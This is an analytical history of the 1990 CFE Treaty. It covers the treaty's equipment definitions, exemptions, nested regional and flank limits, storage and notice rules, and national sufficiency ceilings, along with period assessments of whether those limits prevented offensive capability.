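*Inspections and Verification* sets out the steps to the compromise. The Pact proposed 4,700 aircraft a side, not counting the types it wanted to exclude. NATO accepted 4,700, offered a separate allowance of 500 interceptors and agreed to exempt basic trainers that could not easily take part in an offensive. The Soviet Union asked for allowances of 1,500 interceptors and 1,500 combat trainers, for a total of 7,700 aircraft compared with NATO's 5,200. In July 1990 it reduced its request for trainers to 750, which lowered the total to 6,950, and agreed to count its Backfire bomber. In October the two sides settled on a ceiling of 6,800 with no separate allowances.

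NATO thus won the argument about definitions, and the Soviet Union got a limit close to the one it wanted. The ceiling hardly constrained NATO. If 5,700 was 15 per cent below NATO's holdings, as the White House figures imply, NATO had about 6,700 aircraft, which was already under the final limit, provided that both figures use the same definition.

Land-based naval aircraft caused a separate dispute. The Soviet Union considered them equivalent to the aircraft on NATO's carriers and wanted to constrain both or neither. NATO refused to discuss carriers because that would have implied a commitment to naval arms control. A political declaration outside the treaty allows each group 430 land-based naval aircraft, with no more than 400 for any one country. Without a limit, the Soviet Union could have kept aircraft by moving them from its air force to its navy. The declaration did not cover ground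 weapons, and the Soviet Union's reassignment of army units to the navy soon caused another dispute.

### What the definitions include

Most of the treaty's definitions combine a weapon's purpose with a measurement that an inspector can check.

| Category | What counts | What falls just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tank | Tracked armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes with a fully rotating gun of at least 75 mm; new wheeled vehicles of the same kind | Lighter vehicles with large guns, most of which count as armoured combat vehicles |
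| Armoured combat vehicle | Armoured personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles | Look-alikes that cannot carry an infantry squad; ambulances |
| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 mm and above, mainly for indirect fire at ground targets | Lighter mortars and guns; anti-aircraft guns |
| Combat aircraft | Fixed-wing or swing-wing aircraft with weapons, and versions of them for reconnaissance or electronic warfare | Primary trainers |
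| Attack helicopter | Helicopters with guided weapons and an integrated system for aiming them | Helicopters with only guns, bombs and unguided rockets |

NATO and the Pact did not agree on the minimum weight of a tank until June 1990. NATO first proposed 26 tonnes and then 20, while the Pact wanted to count everything over 16. A high threshold would have let a country keep or build unlimited numbers of light tanks, because they would have counted as neither tanks nor troop carriers. The agreed threshold of 16.5 tonnes exempts few such vehicles, and most of those are limited as heavy armament combat vehicles. This class covers other armoured vehicles of at least 6 tonnes with a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm. Each group of countries may have only 1,500 of them, so a country that designed a 16-tonne tank to avoid the tank limit would soon reach this one.

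The treaty measures weight without fuel, ammunition, crew or removable reactive armour (explosive blocks that crews attach to the hull). A tank's weight under the treaty is therefore the same in storage as when it is ready for battle.

The treaty distinguishes armoured personnel carriers from infantry fighting vehicles by the calibre of their weapons. A personnel carrier transports a squad and, as a rule, has a weapon smaller than 20 mm. An infantry fighting vehicle has a cannon of at least 20 mm, and its troops can normally fire from inside, so it can accompany tanks into a defended position. Each group may have 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, of which only 18,000 may be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament combat vehicles. A group with the full 30,000 must therefore have at least 12,000 personnel carriers.

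For artillery, the negotiators adopted the 100 mm threshold from NATO's own count, not the Pact's 75 mm. Artillery prepares the way for an assault with indirect fire, in which a crew shoots over hills or buildings at a target it cannot see. To discourage new designs that might escape the limit, the treaty also counts any future large direct-fire gun capable of effective indirect fire.

Helicopters were harder to classify because the same airframe can carry troops, rockets or anti-tank missiles. The treaty therefore defines attack helicopters by their equipment, which must include both guided weapons and an integrated fire control and aiming system. Together these allow a helicopter to destroy tanks from a distance. Specialised attack helicopters, such as the American Apache and most versions of the Soviet Hind, always count towards the limit. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's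 *The CFE Treaty* (1991), most helicopters on both sides were multi-purpose models, which a country could convert to support work and so remove from its total. Inspectors may check the conversion. This limit is weaker than the one on tanks, since a country might later put the equipment back, but it spared both sides from destroying machines with many peaceful uses.

A protocol lists the existing models in each category, so an inspector does not have to apply these definitions to every vehicle. The parties update the list as new models appear.

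### Look-alikes and exemptions

Armies build command posts and radio vehicles on the same chassis as troop carriers, so they can look identical from outside or from a satellite. The treaty exempts such a look-alike from the ceilings if it has no gun of 20 mm or more and is built so that it cannot carry an infantry squad. Its owner must still report it in the exchange of information, so other countries know how many there are and can ask whether a vehicle with radios in the back has room for a squad.

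Article III exempts seven groups of weapons that would otherwise count. They are weapons that are:

- still in manufacture;
- in use only for research and development;
- part of historical collections;
- out of service and awaiting disposal;
- awaiting export;
- in the hands of internal security forces;
- in transit through the area for no more than seven days.

Each exemption has an obvious reason, but a country could abuse almost any of them by relabelling weapons. The negotiators therefore required countries to use the exemptions only in line with their "normal practices". If a country reports an unusually high number of exempt weapons in more than two successive years, the other parties may ask it to explain. Some exemptions also have their own limits. For example, a country may have no more than 250 weapons awaiting disposal, or 1 per cent of its holdings if that is more, and no more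 than 200 of these may be ground weapons.

Internal security forces may have armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters outside the ceilings, but not tanks or artillery. Police may need armoured carriers in a riot, but they would find it difficult to justify howitzers. Any infantry fighting vehicles these forces hold beyond the first 1,000 count towards the national total, which prevents a country from disguising an army as a police force.

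### The limit on bridge-layers

The treaty also limits armoured bridge-layers, which are hardly weapons. A bridge-layer carries a folding or sliding bridge, places it across a gap and picks it up again, while its crew stays behind armour. Each group may have up to 740 of them in active units and must keep the rest in designated permanent storage sites.

A bridge-layer cannot take or hold ground, but an armoured column may not get far without one. It is the treaty's clearest example of an attack-enabling component, a part of a military programme that a country needs to carry out a given kind of attack at scale. Gorbachev's promise in December 1988 to withdraw assault-crossing units followed the same logic. A defender has some use for bridge-layers, for example in a counterattack, but needs them less because it fights mostly on its own side of the obstacles and can prepare crossings in advance.

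The limit covers bridge-layers that are ready for use and does not restrict the total stock, so no country has to destroy any. Beyond a small allowance for maintenance, a country must give 42 days' notice before it takes one out of storage and must return it within another 42 days. Each group may have no more than 50 out at a time under this rule. In peacetime a group could therefore have at most about 790 at hand, plus those under maintenance, and any larger number would be a visible breach. Unlike most tanks, bridge-layers may be needed after a flood or damage to permanent bridges, so a country may then take them out at once and give notice as it does so.

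It is less certain how much the limit restrains an attacker. Each group may have 16,500 tanks in active units, so 740 bridge-layers is one for every 22 tanks, which is not obviously too few for an offensive. An attacker could also assign most of them to the divisions making the breakthrough, because the limit has no regional sub-limits. The definition also covers only armoured vehicles that lay and recover their own bridges, so it excludes floating bridges carried on ordinary lorries, which an army would need to cross a river as wide as the Rhine.

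Verification of the limit on bridge-layers is also weaker. The treaty gives inspectors a general right to check compliance, but its list of their specific tasks covers only the ceilings on the five main categories. The negotiators may have regarded the bridge-layer limit as a useful addition that did not need the same effort.

### What the treaty leaves uncounted

The treaty sets no limit on ammunition, fuel, spare parts, supply lorries, command posts or communications, though all of these affect how long an offensive can last. Many such limits would have been hard to verify. An inspector can count tanks in a shed, but shells are numerous and easy to move, and a military lorry may differ little from a civilian one. NATO also had a reason not to raise the subject. Posen had credited it with the larger support organisation, so equal limits on support might have required cuts mainly from the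 West.

The treaty leaves out most infantry weapons for similar reasons. Rifles, machine guns and light mortars are too numerous to count, and they cannot break a defended line on their own. The treaty also sets no limits on portable anti-tank missiles or ground-based air defences. These weapons especially help a defender, so leaving them out favours the defence, whether or not the negotiators intended it.

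The United States at first wanted factory inspections, according to *Inspections and Verification*, but several NATO allies objected that these would apply to them and not to the United States and Canada, whose territory lay outside the treaty area. The treaty lets factories build new tanks, which count toward its limits only once they leave the manufacturing process. A country may also replace an old tank with a much better one, since each counts as one tank.

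The Pact had wanted limits on troops from the start. NATO resisted because the two sides would have had to agree on which personnel to include and how to count them, which they had failed to do for fifteen years. But Bush proposed a ceiling of 275,000 for American and Soviet troops on foreign soil in Europe, and in February 1990 the two governments agreed on 195,000 each in Central Europe. By September the Soviet Union was preparing to withdraw from Eastern Europe altogether, and the two governments dropped the subject. The treaty left troop numbers to later talks.

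### Missiles and Jonathan Dean's proposal

Short-range missiles are the most notable weapons missing from the list. Armed with conventional warheads, they could have struck air bases and road junctions in the first minutes of a war. Jonathan Dean, a former head of the American delegation to the Vienna troop talks, included them in a plan he presented at the Moscow seminar in September 1988.

*Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reduction in Europe* describes Dean's proposal to halve troops and offensive weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals over ten years. He listed six kinds of weapon: tanks, artillery, armoured fighting vehicles, armed helicopters, aircraft and short-range surface-to-surface missiles. The first five are close to the categories in the treaty signed two years later. He counted interceptors as well as ground-attack aircraft, as the negotiators eventually did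 after their long dispute. He would have exempted some American aircraft to compensate NATO for the Pact's air defences and the width of the Atlantic.

Dean would also have kept all six kinds of weapon out of a strip along the inter-German border. It would have been 50 km deep in the west and 100 km deep in the east, because West Germany had less depth to give up. A Soviet plan by Nikolai Kishilov of the Institute for World Economy and International Relations in Moscow proposed 100 km on each side. It covered tactical missiles too and added some naval strike aircraft.

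Even Dean left missiles out of the main negotiation. He proposed separate talks on them between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side would be limited to 300 missiles and could choose between nuclear and conventional warheads. He wanted the limit to cover both kinds partly to meet Soviet concern about nuclear weapons without asking NATO to give them up.

The governments also kept missiles out of the conventional negotiation. In its Comprehensive Concept of arms control, adopted at the Brussels summit, NATO (1989) said that the United States would negotiate on short-range nuclear missiles only once the reduction of conventional forces was under way. NATO still thought it needed these missiles to deter an attack, but West Germany wanted talks at once. The mandate excluded nuclear weapons, but it did not exclude a conventional weapon just because it could also carry a nuclear warhead,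 so it did not by itself rule out missiles with conventional warheads. But a ceiling on missile launchers would have reopened the dispute within NATO over short-range missiles. The treaty's definition of artillery includes rocket launchers but does not mention guided missiles.

### Whether a tank is an offensive weapon

One objection to the list is that defenders need these weapons too. When an attacker breaks through, the defender sends tanks to close the gap and fires artillery at the columns coming through. Some Western strategists at the time argued that NATO should not reduce its ground forces at all. They thought those forces were the right size for the length of the border, and that NATO would still have to defend that border against a concentrated attack even if the Warsaw Pact made much larger cuts.

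NATO invited the objection by taking credit, in its Comprehensive Concept, for the idea of concentrating on "the most offensive equipment", as if some weapons were offensive by nature. The same document describes the aim better when it says that no state should have forces of a "size and configuration" that could lead it to expect a decisive advantage from striking first. That standard concerns how many weapons a state has and how it arranges them. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which sent the treaty to the Senate, likewise refers to equipment "necessary to conduct offensive operations", a description that can also fit weapons useful in defence.

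The treaty allows each side 20,000 tanks, though the consistent policy would have been to ban them if they were offensive by nature. By NATO's count of November 1988, the Warsaw Pact had three tanks for every Western one, and in theory it could have had that advantage along the entire front. With equal totals, it could have reached 3:1 in one sector only by taking tanks from others, where it would then have risked a counterattack.

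The argument over interceptors shows that if the negotiators had tried to sort weapons into offensive and defensive, each side would have called its own weapons defensive and could have found some evidence for it. They made progress on aircraft when they stopped trying to separate the two kinds and set a single limit covering both.

Limits on numbers favour the defence only if an attacker depends on the limited weapons more than a defender does. This is plausible for tanks. A defender can make up for some missing tanks with mines, prepared positions and anti-tank missiles, none of which the treaty limits, while an attacker crossing open ground under fire has fewer substitutes for armour. The case is weaker for artillery and aircraft, which both sides need in much the same way. It is weaker still if the defender has too few units to cover its front. Equal totals also could not prevent a side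 from concentrating its forces, so the negotiators had to limit where the weapons stood and how many were ready for use.

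## Limits by region, storage and country in the 1990 treaty

The treaty sets the same totals for both alliances, each of which it calls a group of States Parties. One group consists of NATO's sixteen members and the other of the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. East Germany had left the eastern side in October 1990, when Germany united. Within the totals, the treaty limits how many ground weapons a group may have ready for use, where in Europe it may keep them, and how many a single country may own. The parties had 40 months after the treaty entered into force to come down to these limits.

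### The ceilings for each group

| Category | Ceiling for each group | Of these, allowed in active units | Left for storage at the full ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 3,500 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 2,700 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | No separate limit | None |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | No separate limit | None |

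Some later accounts give figures that differ from the treaty's. A fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American organisation, puts the ceiling for armoured combat vehicles at 36,000, but Article IV of the treaty allows 30,000. *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, part of a history of the American agency that carried out inspections, adds the two groups' limits together, so its regional limits are twice as high as the treaty's.

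The treaty defines a designated permanent storage site, a fenced depot that a country has declared to the other parties, but it does not define an active unit. Any tank, armoured vehicle or gun outside such a site counts as active, even if it has no crew and stands in an ordinary army warehouse. A country therefore cannot avoid the limit by moving tanks into ordinary storage.

The limit also does not require a group to store any weapons. A group with 16,000 tanks could keep them all in its regiments if it met the regional limits. Even a group at its full ceilings would have to store only 17.5 per cent of its tanks, 15 per cent of its artillery and 9 per cent of its armoured vehicles, less than the roughly 20 per cent of ground weapons that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported each group would have to store.

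### The nested zones

Article IV limits active ground weapons in a series of nested areas. The smallest is the central zone, which lies on both sides of the old frontier. On Soviet territory, the boundaries follow those of the military districts, the army's regional commands.

| Area | NATO territory | Eastern territory | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central zone | Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg | Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
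| The above, plus: | Britain, France, Denmark, Italy | Baltic, Byelorussian, Carpathian and Kiev districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
| All the above, plus: | Spain, Portugal | Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
| Flank zone (separate) | Norway, Iceland, Greece, part of Turkey | Bulgaria, Romania, and the Leningrad, Odessa, North Caucasus and Transcaucasus districts | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |
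| Whole area of application | All | All | 16,500 | 27,300 | 17,000 |

These limits apply to each group, and a weapon counts towards the limit of the group that owns it, wherever it is. Soviet tanks still in eastern Germany after unification would therefore have counted towards the eastern group's limit of 7,500.

The limits in the table overlap, so adding its rows counts some tanks more than once. A Soviet tank in Poland, for example, counts towards the limits of 7,500, 10,300 and 11,800, as well as the overall limit of 16,500. The United States government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, in the part that begins with *Article III*, warns against adding the first three figures to get 29,600 tanks.

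The zones were meant to make an attack at short warning less likely by keeping each alliance from concentrating its weapons near the common border, according to *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The White House told the Senate that the zones would "thin out forces on the central front" while preventing build-ups on the flanks.

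If the eastern group has 7,500 active tanks in the central zone, the most allowed there, it may have 2,800 more in the four western Soviet districts, because the limit for the zone and those districts together is 10,300. It may have another 1,500 in the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts and 4,700 in the flank zone. If the Soviet Union then takes all its own tanks home from the central zone, it may have up to 3,500 more in its western districts, because Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary were entitled to only 4,000 of the zone's 7,500 between them.

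| Active tanks allowed to the eastern group | With the central zone full | After a Soviet withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Central zone | 7,500 | 4,000 |
| Baltic, Byelorussian, Carpathian and Kiev districts | 2,800 | 6,300 |
| Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Flank zone | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Total | 16,500 | 16,500 |

Koulik and Kokoski give 6,260 tanks for the western districts after a withdrawal, 40 fewer than the subtraction yields. Their figures for armoured vehicles and artillery match the subtraction's results.

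A group can pull its forces back from the central zone without reducing its total, but it cannot bring them forward past the central limit. If the Soviet Union emptied the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts, it still could not send those 1,500 tanks to Poland once the central zone held the group's limit of 7,500. On Thomson's figures for Soviet reinforcements, moving a tank from Czechoslovakia to Byelorussia would have given NATO one to two weeks' more warning.

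The nesting of the zones alone would seem to allow weapons to move outward, but the Soviet Union insisted on writing this down. It was withdrawing from Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Germany and, according to the American analysis, wanted to be sure it could use the returning weapons to fill its allowance at home. The resulting paragraph covers only movement from the central zone to the area around it. NATO feared that this might be read as the only movement allowed, so it insisted on a general rule for all the zones.

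The general rule also repeats a principle of international law, that a country may station forces in another only with the host's agreement. This mattered more to Hungary than the numerical limits. Even if the limits for the central zone left room for thousands of Soviet tanks, the treaty gave the Soviet Union no right to put any in Hungary without its consent.

The Kiev district also has its own limit of 2,250 tanks, 2,500 armoured combat vehicles and 1,500 artillery pieces, including those in storage. According to Koulik and Kokoski, placing Kiev in the second area made the Soviet reductions on the flanks smaller and those nearer the centre larger. The extra limit probably served to reassure countries to the south. Kiev was the farthest of the four western districts from Germany but adjoined two flank districts, so without the limit the Soviet Union could have gathered a large force just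 outside the flank zone.

### The flank zone

If the treaty had only nested limits, a group could have moved its unused central allowance to the edges of Europe. In theory, it could have put all its weapons opposite Norway or Turkey. Article V therefore sets a separate limit for the flank zone, equal to the overall ceiling minus the limit for the three inner areas. For active tanks, this is 16,500 minus 11,800, or 4,700. A group may move a tank from Germany to Moscow, but it may move one to the Caucasus only if it is below its flank limit.

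Bulgaria was entitled to 1,475 tanks and Romania to 1,375, and all of these would have counted as active because neither country could have storage sites on its territory. If both used their full entitlements, the limit left the Soviet Union only 1,850 active tanks for four districts between the Arctic and the Caucasus. This allowance became the subject of a long dispute after the Soviet Union broke up.

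Because the north and south shared one limit, it did not prevent the Soviet Union from putting all 1,850 tanks in the Leningrad district. Norway was entitled to 170 tanks. The entitlements of Norway, Greece and Turkey add up to exactly the limit of 4,700, so NATO seems to have set them to match it.

The treaty lets a group temporarily reinforce the flank zone with another 459 tanks, 723 armoured combat vehicles and 420 artillery pieces, with no more than a third of each going to any one country. According to the American analysis, the negotiators added the one-third limit to constrain Soviet forces. The group need not give notice until the deployment begins, and the treaty does not say how long "temporary" is. Up to 153 extra tanks could therefore arrive in one country quickly and stay indefinitely. That would trouble its neighbours but would hardly be enough for a large offensive.

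### Why aircraft and helicopters have no zones

A group may base all its combat aircraft and attack helicopters anywhere in the area of application, including the central zone. According to the American analysis, the treaty sets no regional limits on them because their mobility would have made such limits extremely difficult to carry out and verify. A fighter flying at 800 km/h can cover the 1,600 km from Moscow to Berlin in about two hours. Inspectors who counted the aircraft on a Polish airfield in the morning might have found a different number by the afternoon, and a country that had obeyed a regional limit for years could have broken it within a day.

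The argument is weaker for helicopters, which are slower and need more fuel stops, though they too can cross a zone in a day. In both cases the omission leaves a gap in the protection against surprise attack, since a group could base aircraft close to the enemy airfields it meant to strike first.

### Storage and the 42-day notice

The part of the American analysis that begins with *Article IX* gives two reasons NATO had for the storage rules. NATO wanted to reduce each side's capability for surprise attack by making part of its equipment less ready for combat. It also wanted to protect the American stocks in Germany known as POMCUS, which were complete sets of unit equipment that soldiers flown from the United States could collect on arrival.

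The treaty allows NATO 7,500 tanks in active units in the central zone. Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium were entitled to 5,243 tanks between them. If they kept all of these in active units at home, only 2,257 places were left for the other allies, and the United States alone was entitled to 4,006 tanks. Storing American tanks solved this problem, because stored tanks don't count toward the central limit and the treaty allows depots anywhere in the three inner areas. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that NATO could meet the storage requirement without any major change to the existing American stocks.

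The same rule lets a group keep far more than 7,500 tanks near the border. The ceiling for the three inner areas, including storage, is 15,300. A group with 7,500 active tanks in the central zone could in theory store another 7,800 there if it kept none in the rest of the inner areas. Protection against a rapid attack would then depend on how well the rules keep the stored tanks out of use.

Article X describes the depots closely:

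- A continuous fence at least 1.5 m high must surround the site, with no more than three gates for equipment.
- The site may contain sheds and workshops, but no firing range or training area.
- Only guards, operating staff and maintenance crews may be stationed inside.
- The owner must tell all the other parties where the site is and how many weapons of each type it contains.

To take weapons out of storage, the owner must notify the others at least 42 days ahead and state how many it will remove, where they will go and what it will use them for. It must return them within 42 days, unless they went to a factory for rebuilding. Under this procedure, a group may have no more than 550 tanks, 1,000 armoured combat vehicles and 300 artillery pieces out of storage at one time.

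States may remove a smaller number of items from storage for repair and maintenance without giving notice. The limit for each category at each site is ten items or 10 per cent, rounded up to an even number, whichever is less. A depot with 60 tanks may therefore have six out for maintenance, while one with 500 may have only ten.

A group with 16,500 active tanks and 3,500 in storage could thus have 17,050 outside its depots after giving notice, plus any under maintenance. The remaining stored tanks, nearly 3,000, would have to stay in the depots. The six-week notice period is twice as long as the three weeks NATO had for preparation in Thomson's most favourable scenario.

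The storage rule is more useful for giving warning than for delaying an attack. An attacker would be unlikely to give six weeks' notice, and the fence would not hold it up for long. If one tank a minute drove through each of three gates, a depot of 500 tanks would be empty in less than three hours. The American analysis also notes that the treaty does not prohibit a country from putting a depot next to an active unit, so trained crews could be waiting nearby. Without the rule, a government that saw hundreds of tanks leaving a depot would have to decide whether they were going to an exercise. Under the treaty, it can check whether it has received notice and whether the number is within the limit. If either condition is not met, the other side has broken the treaty, whatever it says about its intentions.

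The rule also restricted a defender. American soldiers flown to Germany in a crisis could not lawfully have taken more than 550 tanks from storage, apart from the maintenance allowance, and would have had to wait six weeks even for those. NATO would presumably have broken the rule if it had been sure an attack was coming. But its members might not have agreed on that in time, and opening the depots would have given the other side evidence of a breach.

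Aircraft and helicopters have no storage rules, because the treaty does not limit how many of them may be in active units.

### The one-third rule

If the treaty had limited only the alliances, the Soviet Union could have taken any share of the eastern total, including all 20,000 tanks if its allies had given theirs up. Article VI therefore limits what any one country may own to "approximately one-third" of the combined total for both groups. The negotiators called this the sufficiency rule.

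| Category | Limit for one country | Share of both groups' total | Share of one group's total | Soviet entitlement, November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 13,300 | 33.3% | 66.5% | 13,150 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 20,000 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 13,700 | 34.3% | 68.5% | 13,175 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,150 | 37.9% | 75.7% | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,500 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 1,500 |

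The one-country limits for aircraft and helicopters are clearly above a third of the total, which would have been about 4,530 aircraft and 1,330 helicopters. The aircraft limit came from a bargain between James Baker, the American secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. When they met in New York in late September 1990, Baker was still saying publicly that the treaty might have to leave aircraft out. By early October they had settled on 5,150 for one country, which according to *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* was the minimum the Soviet High Command thought it needed. The delegations in Vienna did not agree on 6,800 for each group until 15 October, so the ministers had fixed the Soviet number before anyone knew what share of the total it would be.

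The rule is also looser for ground weapons than the 30 per cent limit NATO first proposed, allowing any one country 1,300 more tanks.

The rule applied to every country, but in practice it restricted only the Soviet Union. Germany had the largest tank entitlement in NATO, at 4,166. According to the American analysis of Article VI, the rule was meant to prevent any one state from acquiring "an overwhelming preponderance" in the weapons most relevant to a large-scale surprise attack. Koulik and Kokoski quote the political principle behind it, that no single state should have "a dominant position in the new Europe".

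The rule became more important as the Warsaw Pact fell apart. Equal totals for two alliances make sense if the members of each alliance fight together. By November 1990 it was doubtful that Polish or Hungarian divisions would join a Soviet attack, so the realistic comparison was between NATO and the Soviet Union alone. NATO's members had together claimed 19,142 tanks, nearly one and a half times the Soviet entitlement.

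### National entitlements

A group ceiling leaves unclear which country is responsible for a breach. If the eastern group had 20,500 tanks, all six members might be in breach, or none might accept the blame. Article VII therefore requires each country to declare a maximum for each category and makes it alone responsible for keeping to that number. The members of each group agree how to divide its total. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, NATO did this informally in Brussels, while the Warsaw Pact states signed a treaty on it in Budapest on 3 November 1990.

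The eastern states divided up their ceilings completely, while NATO left 858 tanks and 1,714 artillery pieces unclaimed. A NATO member could therefore raise its tank entitlement somewhat without an ally lowering its own, though it still had to give all the parties 90 days' notice and consult its group. In the east, any increase required another member to lower its maximum by the same amount.

No country had to accept a lower maximum, so the Soviet Union could not take over part of Poland's entitlement without Polish consent. Even with consent, it could have gained no more than 150 tanks before reaching the limit of 13,300. A country also kept any entitlement it did not use. If Poland had scrapped 500 tanks for lack of money, no other member could automatically have acquired 500 more.

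Ninety days before the end of the reduction period, countries also had to declare how they divided their maximums among the regions. If a group then had too many tanks in the central zone, the other parties could tell which country had exceeded its share.

### Which limits affect which kind of attack

The treaty's preamble names surprise attack and large-scale offensive action together, without connecting either to a particular limit. The American analysis connects storage to surprise attack and the limit on active units to large-scale attack, but its passage on the one-third rule combines the two in the phrase "large-scale surprise attack". The time an attacker has to prepare helps distinguish them. This distinction is an inference from how the limits work, and the negotiators did not set it out in the treaty.

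An attacker striking within days has to use the forces already near the border. For the eastern group, these would have included at most 7,500 active tanks in the central zone. The overall ceiling has little effect on such an attack. If the negotiators had halved it to 10,000 and set no regional limits, a group could have put all 10,000 tanks in the central zone, 2,500 more active tanks than the treaty allows there. The limits on position and storage, together with the notice period, therefore matter most against surprise attack.

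With several months to prepare, an attacker could bring tanks from Moscow by rail and find crews for the tanks in storage. By then its preparations would be obvious, and it would have little reason to respect the zones or give notice. The zone and storage rules would make the build-up visible early, but they would not reduce the force that attacked. The overall ceilings and the limits on single countries would do more to reduce that force, because an attacker could not quickly replace the thousands of its own tanks that it had destroyed under the treaty.

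On this reasoning, the limit on active units mainly guards against surprise attack, although the American analysis presents it as a check on large-scale attack. The limit reduces the number of tanks available in the first days by up to 3,500, but a country preparing for a long campaign can bring those tanks back into service.

The overall ceilings also have a weakness, because they apply only west of the Urals. A country could keep any number of tanks in Siberia and bring them back for a long campaign. Article XIX lets the other parties leave the treaty if a country builds up enough weapons outside the limits to pose "an obvious threat to the balance of forces" in Europe. They could then rearm, but only after giving 150 days' notice, and the other country would already have its tanks.

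## Would the limits prevent an attack? Assessments from 1988 to 1991

The mandate did not define an offensive capability, so no one could tell from the treaty's limits alone whether a country had lost it. American analysts tried to find out by estimating how a war between the remaining forces would go. Some compared the weapons each side could bring to the battlefield, some calculated how many divisions it takes to hold a front, and others simulated the fighting. By 1991 they broadly agreed that no country could launch a large offensive in Europe at short notice, but they still disagreed about whether equal armies become safer as they shrink.

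They also had to decide what a successful defence was. A doctoral thesis at RAND's graduate school, *Conventional forces in Europe*, argued that analysts had many techniques for assessing the balance but paid too little attention to what made it stable. *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability* (Davis, Howe and colleagues, 1989), a RAND study for the Pentagon, called a balance stable if the defender would probably win and both sides knew it. But winning could mean stopping the attacker at the border, denying it any lasting gain, or falling back and then recovering the lost ground. NATO could pass one of these tests and fail another with the same forces. The RAND team would have accepted a defence that held the border in most plausible scenarios and restored it by counterattack in the worst.

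### Comparing forces before the battle

The simplest method adds up each side's weapons and divides one total by the other. The US Army's scoring system rates each model against others of its type, so a modern tank counts for more than an old one. It then weights the types against each other and adds up the scores for the whole force. In *Budgetary and Military Consequences of the CFE Treaty* (1991), the Congressional Budget Office applied this system to ground forces and a similar one to aircraft.

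| Forces compared | Ground forces, Central Europe | Air forces |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact to NATO, 1988 | 1.5:1 | 1.1:1 |
| Warsaw Pact to NATO, after the unilateral cuts | 1.2:1 | No separate figure |
| Soviet Union alone to NATO, after those cuts | About 1:1 | 0.9:1 |
| Soviet Union alone to NATO, under the treaty | 0.6:1 | 0.8:1 |

By these figures, the treaty changed the ground balance more than either the unilateral cuts or the loss of Moscow's allies. But the measured effect of each change depends on the order in which they are counted. If the Pact had survived, the treaty would have left the two alliances with equal numbers of weapons, and a later break-up of the Pact would have accounted for much of the fall to 0.6:1.

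The ratios compare the two sides after both have mobilised and received all their reinforcements but before fighting begins. They are therefore useful mainly for assessing a long campaign and of little use for assessing a surprise attack, which would come before the reinforcements arrived. They also leave out combat losses, and the Budget Office itself considered them only a rough guide.

By this measure, NATO would have an advantage of 1.7:1 over the Soviet Union under the treaty, larger than the 1.5:1 advantage the Pact had lost, which had been a reason for alarm in 1988. Under the mandate, every participant was to give up the capability for large-scale offensive action. A ratio of total forces is probably a poor test of that capability, since an attacker also needs its forces in the right place, with supplies and a route forward. If it were a good test, NATO would have acquired the capability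 that the mandate was meant to eliminate.

### How many divisions a front needs

A defender has to cover its whole front, however small the enemy's army is. Davis and colleagues therefore estimated what planners called the operational minimum, the density of forces needed to hold ground for about a week, or indefinitely against an equal enemy. They could leave out the enemy's total strength because an attacker can fit only so many divisions into a stretch of front before they get in each other's way and become easy targets. In open country, perhaps six attacking divisions could operate on 25 km of front, or about 4 km each. Thomson's figure of 12.5 km per attacking division is closer to the average that Davis and colleagues expected across the front of a whole attacking army.

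The basic formula is simple:

Divisions needed = (length of front ÷ length each division can hold) × (1 + share added for reserves)

The number of divisions NATO needed depended on how much front it had to defend and how much each division could cover. With a front of 750 km, 25 km for each division and reserves equal to half the divisions at the front, NATO needed 30 × 1.5 = 45 divisions. Some analysts counted only the 300 km that they thought tanks could use and gave each division 30 km, which reduced the requirement to 10 × 1.5 = 15. Davis and colleagues had seen people present both figures seriously. NATO expected to have the equivalent of about 40 American armoured divisions in the first month of a war, which was either slightly too few or more than twice as many as it needed.

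The RAND team thought it a mistake to ignore difficult terrain. The German army had attacked through the forests of the Ardennes in 1940, and logging roads ran through even the thickest woods along the inner-German border. A defender could cover such ground with fewer tanks but would still need plenty of soldiers, preferably mobile infantry. As a rule of thumb, the team gave each division 20 km in open country, 30 km in mixed terrain, 40 km in rough terrain and 60 km in dense towns or steep mountains. They estimated that the whole front needed 27 equivalent divisions with about 8,000 tanks, but accepted that reasonable estimates could range from the low 20s to the mid-30s in divisions.

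If a third of those 27 divisions were in reserve, the 18 in the line would each have to cover about 42 km. That seems reasonable only if much of the border is hard to cross. The team's evidence from the Second World War suggests that a thin line can be dangerous. At Kursk in 1943, Soviet divisions holding 5 to 10 km each stopped a German offensive. The Soviet army then counterattacked and broke through German divisions holding 15 to 21 km each. The team estimated that a division of that time had at most 0.4 times the strength of a modern one, so the German line was about as thin as one modern division for every 38 to 50 km. But the Soviet army also greatly outnumbered the Germans, so we can't tell from these battles how much of the result was due to density alone.

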